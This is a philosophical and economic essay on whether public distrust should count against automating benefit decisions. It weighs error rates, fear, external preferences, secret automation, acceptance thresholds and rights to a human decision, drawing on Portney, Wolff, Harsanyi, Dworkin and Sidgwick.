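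Portney asked what the treatment's benefits are worth each year. Economists usually measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, which gives $1 million. If only the effect on health matters, the answer is zero. He allowed any figure in between as an answer and did not give his own.

He then changed the story so that a company has polluted the water, a careful survey has produced the figure of $1,000 a person, and someone has sued. He asked whether readers who had answered $1 million would now make the company pay that much in damages, although the experts still find no danger.

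A reader can consistently support the treatment but reject the damages, because a fear can be a real harm even if nobody else should have to pay for it. Residents who spend their own money on peace of mind harm nobody. But if the imaginary benefits agency keeps officials to reassure the public, 4,000 more claimants a year get a wrong decision, and some of them may never have wanted the reassurance.

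### What it costs to reassure rail passengers

The British public has demanded something similar on the railways. In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, the philosopher Wolff (2006) cites a study that asked about 1,000 people how many passengers die in British rail accidents each year. The average guess, excluding extreme answers, was 99. The actual figure over the previous decade was about six a year, while about 3,500 people a year died on the roads.

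Britain had recently spent about £585 million on equipment that makes a collision less likely when a train passes a red light. It cost between £5 million and £20 million per life saved. A more thorough system under discussion would have cost at least £3.6 billion, or close to £100 million per passenger's life saved, though most of its defenders justified it by its commercial benefits. Safety regulators normally valued preventing a death at a little over £1 million. By some calculations, spending the £585 million on road safety instead would have prevented about ten times as many deaths.

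Caution can even cause deaths. After a derailment at Hatfield killed four people, the rail network imposed speed limits while engineers checked the track. Trains became so unreliable that many passengers drove instead, which by one estimate led to as many as five additional road deaths in the first month.

Wolff argues that all this was irrational only if the sole purpose of safety policy is to save lives. People also want to feel safe. They mind more about deaths that are somebody's fault, and they can be ashamed to live in a country where such things happen. He compares a derailment caused by faulty maintenance with one caused by a car that bursts a tyre and skids onto the line. The same number of people may die, but the public will blame the railway far more for the first. Wolff wants an accurate account of what people care about before anyone decides how much of it should count. He does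 not claim that regulators should give way to fear, blame and shame.

Regulators have sometimes let such concerns count. Britain's Health and Safety Executive doubled the value of preventing a death if the cause was cancer, because people dread cancer more. An agency could likewise count a machine's mistake as worse than an official's. If each counted one and a half times, the machine's 8,000 errors would count as much as the officials' 12,000, and its advantage would be gone. But a woman wrongly refused food money is just as hungry whether a machine or an official refused her. Giving the machine's errors 50% more weight would need some further justification, such as that being refused by a machine insults her. Her neighbours' embarrassment at living in a country that uses one seems much too weak a reason.

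### Where the comparison breaks down

The people of Happyville want their water treated because they want it to be safe, and it already is. If they believed the assessors, they would have no reason to want the treatment. But someone who wants a human judge may believe every published error rate and still want one. In the hiring experiment, American job seekers valued an appeal just as much when they read that the system made few mistakes. Ten leading statisticians could determine how often a machine makes mistakes, but they have no special knowledge of whether a defendant is owed a human judge.

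Portney also stipulates that the residents' distrust is mistaken, because the assessors are independent, unanimous and right. Australians, however, were right to distrust the government's assurances about Robodebt. Everyone in Happyville wants the same thing and would pay the same amount for it, whereas a majority that wants human officials may consist mostly of people who will never file a claim.

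The puzzle therefore applies only to people who refuse automation because of a false belief about accuracy. They are hard to identify, because someone who is told the machine makes fewer errors and doesn't believe it gives a pollster the same answer as someone who believes it and still wants an official to decide. This report counts both towards public insistence, though a utilitarian has reason to treat them differently.

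### Correcting the belief, or counting the fear

The cheapest way to deal with a false belief is to tell people the truth, if they will accept it. Portney rules this out by making the residents impossible to persuade. Wolff thinks persuasion is not much easier in real life. He says public information campaigns are expensive and rarely more than slightly effective, partly because people distrust nearly everyone who could run one. He reluctantly admits that the most cost-effective way to calm people may be to spend huge sums on almost useless safety devices. He gives the whistle on an aircraft life jacket as an old, cheap example of such a device.

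If the belief won't change, a utilitarian must decide whether to count a wish that depends on it. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* quotes Dudley and Mannix, who would count it in full. They say that an honest cost-benefit analysis reflects what consumers think, not what the regulator believes they should think, and that governments don't change election results on the theory that voters are biased. This is a sound warning to officials who think they know best, but the argument is stronger for people spending their own money than for a public whose reassurance deprives other people of a correct decision.

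In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi describes a man called Ron who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. Medicine A would cure him, and B would do nothing. Harsanyi says that Ron's real interest lies in his informed preference, the one he would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them, so Ron really prefers A. On this view, the people of Happyville don't really prefer to buy the treatment.

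Their fear remains, and it is unpleasant whether or not it is justified. Harsanyi suggests using a person's own informed preferences to decide how much weight to give displeasure based on false information, which would presumably be less than the weight given to other displeasure. That puts the benefit in Happyville somewhere between zero and $1 million, which seems right, because a woman who learns that she had nothing to fear can still wish that someone had spared her the sleepless nights.

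A claimant who wants an official to decide because she thinks officials make fewer mistakes is in Ron's position. But if she knows the error rates and wants to be heard by a person, her situation is different and her preference should count in full. An agency could wrongly treat an informed claimant as if she were mistaken about accuracy. Doctors can test which medicine cures pneumonia, but an official who says that claimants would choose the machine if they understood it better may just be describing his own preference.

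### Preferences about how the state treats others

Most people who want officials to decide benefit claims are thinking about other people's claims. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences about what others should get "external preferences", and thought that a utilitarian should ignore them. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, explains how they differ from personal preferences with the example of a law school that excludes Black students. A white applicant's preference for the policy is personal if he favours it because it improves his own chances of a place, but external if he favours it because he despises Black people.

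Dworkin argued that counting external preferences undermines the equality that makes utilitarianism attractive, because a person's prospects would depend on how much other people respected or liked him, as well as on what they wanted for themselves. He called this a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that excluding external preferences is undercounting, because it denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it is supposed to prove, but he still adopts a version of the distinction between personal and external preferences. He does so partly because a utilitarian who counts other people's moral opinions becomes a "political pollster", who acts on views because they are popular even though he believes they are false.

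For the benefits agency, counting only claimants instead of all five million adults means that each person's dislike of the machine must be 50 times as strong to justify keeping the officials, as calculated earlier. A utilitarian who accepts Dworkin's rule will therefore find automation much easier to justify.

However, the rule excludes kind preferences as well as contemptuous ones. A retired nurse who hates the thought of poor people pleading with a machine has an external preference, and so does her neighbour who hopes the machine will refuse them. Harsanyi's approach is less drastic. As Chang describes it, he leaves moral preferences out of the sum but treats sympathy for others as a personal preference. The nurse's sympathy would therefore count, though most people care less about strangers than about themselves and their families. Her opinion that claimants deserve a human decision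 would still be excluded.

A utilitarian can't answer the nurse's opinion just by leaving it out of the sum of welfare. She is saying that claimants are owed something, and if she is right, they are owed it whether or not she is upset. Counting her distress would misunderstand her, because she isn't asking the agency to spare her feelings.

### Automating without telling anyone

People can't be distressed by a machine they don't know about, so an agency that secretly let the machine decide would seem to keep errors to 8,000 without upsetting the public.

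Henry Sidgwick, a 19th-century utilitarian, took this kind of reasoning far. In a passage from *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), he says that it may be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, and that this opinion should itself be kept "comparatively secret". Lying was one of his examples. An occasional lie may do more good than harm, but if everybody agreed that useful lies were permissible, the feeling that keeps most people honest would fade. Ordinary people might also misapply a complicated rule with many exceptions. He therefore thought it might be best if only an enlightened few knew some of the exceptions.

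The philosopher Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. His criticism applies to an agency that knows what the public would refuse and hides it from them.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). Consequentialism is the view, which utilitarians share, that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. They argue that it seems to imply that an act can be right in secret and wrong in the open, and that accepting this helps explain why we should believe the theory even while we disapprove of some of its implications. They are surely correct about the logic, because if only results matter, openness matters only for its results. But Brad Hooker notes in his reply, *Publicity in morality*, that they also accept strong reasons for openness and for avoiding secret morality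 in most circumstances. Their defence therefore gives a government department little encouragement to act in secret.

Secret automation looks like a poor gamble even on utilitarian terms. Suppose that exposure would do as much damage as 30,000 errors, because claimants would stay away for years and the agency would have to bring back its officials. Secrecy prevents 4,000 errors a year, so it is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of exposure is below about 13%. If 20 engineers and managers know the secret, and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it each year, the chance of exposure is 18%. Secrecy also makes the machine's faults harder to find, because a claimant who believes that somebody read her file will blame a strange refusal on one careless official.

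*Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, by the philosopher Adrian Piper, compares Sidgwick's secret utilitarian with Thomas Hobbes's free rider. Both break the rules and hide it, because their plans work only while society remains stable. The secretive agency is in much the same position. It relies on people's trust in human officials while making that trust unfounded.

Today the secret would more likely take the form of an official who signs thousands of decisions she has not read, while the agency tells the public that a person makes every one. European regulators already say that token involvement of this kind does not satisfy Article 22. The official's signature resembles Wolff's almost useless safety devices, except that it comforts claimants only if they falsely believe that somebody considered their case. A passenger can still like having the whistle after learning that it has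 probably never saved anyone.

Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not be made public. That test seems to fit this practice, since an agency could hardly announce that its officials sign unread decisions so that claimants will think someone has read them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a difficulty with using the test this way, because a police raid on a local mafia can be just even though announcing its date would ruin it.

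The difficulty goes away if we apply the test to the general policy. A government can tell everyone that police carry out surprise raids, and the raids will still work. An agency can announce that it keeps its methods for detecting fraud confidential. But it can't announce the policy of empty signatures without defeating the policy's purpose. This fits how most people defend state secrets. They usually take openness as the democratic default and then argue for exceptions (Mokrosinska 2018).

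An honest letter could instead say that a machine made the decision, name the official responsible for the machine, and explain that another official will hear an appeal. This would give the claimant somebody to complain to, though it would bring back the distress that secrecy was meant to avoid.

### Three ways to put acceptance into the calculation

If the agency is open about using the machine, it has to take into account how people will react. It can treat acceptance as a weight, a cause or a constraint. Both the agency and the figures here are invented.

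If acceptance is treated as a weight, the distress automation causes is weighed against the errors it prevents. The machine prevents 4,000 errors in 100,000 claims, or one for every 25, so automation is better only if the average distress per claim is below 4% of the harm of an error. If a wrong decision is as bad as losing $1,000, the distress must be less bad than losing $40. Harsanyi's approach would raise the limit. Suppose that half the distress comes from a mistaken belief about accuracy, and that informed claimants would give that half only half its usual weight. Three quarters of the distress would then count, so automation would be better if the total distress per claim was below about 5.3% of the harm of an error.

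Public acceptance can affect a policy's results by changing what people do. *Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) compares two directors who both want to maximise the town's welfare. The populist relies on the residents' beliefs about the water, and the paternalist relies on his own. Even the paternalist may pay to treat water he believes is harmless, because he has to allow for how residents will respond. For example, if they would otherwise spend more on bottled water than the treatment costs, treating the water would leave them better off.

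Benefit claimants might respond by not applying. Count each eligible person who stops applying as one error, since she goes without money that the law gives her. The machine would have decided 8% of these claims wrongly anyway, so each person who stays away adds only 0.92 of an error to the total. If *n* people stay away, the total is

8,000 + 0.92*n*.

This reaches the officials' 12,000 when *n* is about 4,350. If more than 4.35% of claimants are eligible and give up, automation does more harm than good, even if nobody else minds it. *n* should be a net figure, because some people who now avoid the office may apply once they no longer have to face an official. Huq's point that officials can humiliate people suggests this group could be large.

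The agency can use both methods together. If 2,000 people stay away, automation still prevents 2,160 errors. But the officials become the better choice if being judged by a machine bothers the remaining 98,000 claimants, on average, by more than 2.2% of the harm of an error.

As a constraint, acceptance limits which options the agency may choose. Suppose that 90% of adults accept the agency's arrangements when officials decide every claim, and 40% do when the machine decides every claim. Between these two points, acceptance falls steadily as the share of automated claims rises. If the agency must keep acceptance at 60% or more, it can automate at most 60% of claims, which leaves 9,600 errors a year.

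| Acceptance required | Claims the machine decides | Errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 8,000 |
| 50% | 80% | 8,800 |
| 60% | 60% | 9,600 |
| 70% | 40% | 10,400 |
| 80% | 20% | 11,200 |
| 90% | None | 12,000 |

Raising the required acceptance by one point means the machine decides 2,000 fewer claims, which adds 80 errors. Economists call this increase in errors the constraint's shadow price, which is the loss in whatever is being maximised when the constraint is tightened by one unit.

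The shadow price also shows the value of changing people's minds. If publishing audited error rates raised acceptance by five points at every level of automation, the agency could let the machine decide 70% of claims and prevent another 400 errors a year. The agency could then compare the cost of the audits with the cost of other ways to prevent 400 errors.

In practice, acceptance probably depends on which claims the machine decides as well as how many. In an earlier example, the machine approved 70,000 claims and officials decided the 30,000 it would have refused, which left 9,200 errors. If 60% of the public would accept that arrangement, it would satisfy the constraint with 400 fewer errors than automating a random 60% of claims. Refused claimants would also have a person to blame, because officials would make every refusal.

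### What could fix the threshold

The arithmetic gives no reason for the agency to require 60% acceptance rather than 45% or 75%. The reason might be practical, if voters would throw out the government or claimants would stop cooperating once acceptance fell below 60%. A utilitarian can agree to a threshold of that kind, but acceptance then matters only because of its effects, which set in suddenly below 60%. If people complained but kept applying, there would be no such reason for the threshold.

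A majority in a poll doesn't have the authority of an elected legislature, so the fact that majorities decide elections doesn't justify setting the threshold at half. Voters choose representatives after a campaign, and those representatives answer for the results. Someone who tells a pollster that she dislikes the machine may have thought about it for only a minute, and nobody will hold her responsible for what follows.

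The threshold can't come from a right to a human decision either. A claimant who has such a right keeps it even if 95% of the public would be happy to leave her case to a machine, and she can presumably waive it if she prefers the machine, even if 95% disapprove. Estlund's requirement that a justification be acceptable to all qualified points of view doesn't supply a percentage either, because it concerns what reasonable people could accept, not how many people do accept it.

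Somebody with the authority to choose a number must therefore do so. A legislature could say that the agency may automate a class of claims only if a council of claimants approves, or only if support reaches a certain level in a properly run survey. The agency would then have to obey the limit even if its director thought that one more point of acceptance did not justify 80 more errors a year. Legislators should consider how many extra errors a limit would cause before they set it, and review the limit when better machines increase that number. Requiring 60% acceptance instead of 40% means that 1,600 more people a year get a wrong decision.

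Under this arrangement, the agency must treat public acceptance as a constraint, while the legislature can weigh it against other considerations. A utilitarian has good reason to support this division, because an agency that could set the limit aside whenever its own calculations favoured automation would be judging its own case, as the Australian government did with Robodebt. The arrangement is less attractive to someone who believes in a right to a human decision, since the legislature could lower the limit to zero.

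A limit based on acceptance alone also gives the agency an incentive to hide its machine's mistakes, since that may be an easier way to meet the target than improving the machine. The legislature would also have to require independent audits so that people know what they are accepting.

### Whether a right has a price

Even if people have a right to a human decision, a right that no benefit could override looks hard to defend when errors kill people. In the earlier ambulance example, an absolute right to a human dispatcher would lead to 20 more deaths a year, and few people having a heart attack would want to insist on that right.

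Many philosophers who believe in rights therefore hold a more moderate view, that a right can't be traded for small gains but can be overridden when enough is at stake. But it is hard to say how to measure what is at stake. If the measure is the total harm prevented, a right could depend on the size of the country. Suppose the right is overridden once automation would prevent 10,000 errors a year. At an agency with 100,000 claims a year, automation would prevent only 4,000 errors, so claimants would keep their right. At an equally accurate agency with a million claims, it would prevent 40,000, so claimants would lose theirs. Yet automation would change each claimant's chance of a wrong decision by the same amount at both agencies.

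A better measure compares the harm prevented with the number of people whose right is overridden. The benefits machine prevents one wrong decision for every 25 people it judges. If the ambulance service takes 50,000 calls a year, its machine saves one life for every 2,500 calls. This measure doesn't depend on the size of the country. It also means that a right to a human decision can protect benefit claimants but be overridden for ambulance callers, because a life is worth so much more than a benefit payment.

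A utilitarian can object, with some truth, that a right that can be traded off against errors is only a large weight. But a right still differs from a weight because the claimant can give it up, and this often makes the threshold unnecessary. At the benefits agency, the people who hold the right also suffer the additional errors, so the agency can give each of them the error rates and let her choose. A caller who can't breathe is in no state to choose, but the service can reasonably presume that she wants whichever dispatcher is less likely to overlook her.

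The threshold matters most when having a human decide one person's case puts someone else in danger. A defendant who insists on a human judge at his bail hearing may benefit from the judge's mistakes, while another person becomes the victim of a crime. In the New York simulation, the model would also have reduced re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery. The defendant can't waive the victim's interest, and nobody can ask the victim in advance. If the state keeps the judge, it has to explain to future victims why the defendant's claim outweighs theirs. That would be fairly easy if the judge were only slightly worse than a machine, but not if she freed twice as many people who went on to kill.

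### Whether prejudice could claim the same protection

A constraint based on how many people accept a decision-maker leaves out their reasons. Chang recounts a case of this kind that Williams used against utilitarianism, in which most citizens despise a small minority so strongly that they dislike even knowing it is there. If the majority is large and prejudiced enough, a utilitarian calculation could favour removing the minority.

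The utilitarian philosopher R.M. Hare replied that such cases are unrealistic, since actual Nazis' desire to be rid of Jews was not intense enough to outweigh the suffering they caused. Chang answers that the desire doesn't have to be intense. However little each bigot's satisfaction counts, enough bigots would together outweigh the suffering of a few victims. Giving prejudiced preferences a lower weight only raises the number of bigots required, so Chang concludes that a liberal theory has to exclude such preferences altogether.

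The same thing could happen at the benefits agency. Suppose that its officials wrongly refuse migrants far more often than other people, that the machine treats everyone alike, and that many citizens prefer the officials for that reason. A rule requiring 60% acceptance would then protect the officials' bias, and migrants would suffer many of the additional errors. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1984 in *Palmore v. Sidoti*, where a divorced mother had lost custody of her child after marrying a man of another race. The Court held that the law might be unable to control private prejudice but must not give effect to it. An agency could likewise refuse to count opposition that depends on keeping someone else at a disadvantage.

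The wish for a human judge is not generally of this kind. Most people who hold it want a person to decide for everybody, themselves included, and they can want this without thinking that anyone is worth less than anyone else. But people rarely admit to prejudice in a survey, and someone who prefers human officials because they treat migrants harshly can easily say that she values the human touch.

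A survey experiment could help separate the two. Researchers could randomly vary whether the officials in a description favour the majority, migrants or nobody, while keeping the officials' overall error rate the same. If people want officials just as much in all three cases, their preference probably has little to do with who benefits. If support is lower when officials don't favour the majority, the legislature could disregard the difference when deciding how much acceptance to require.
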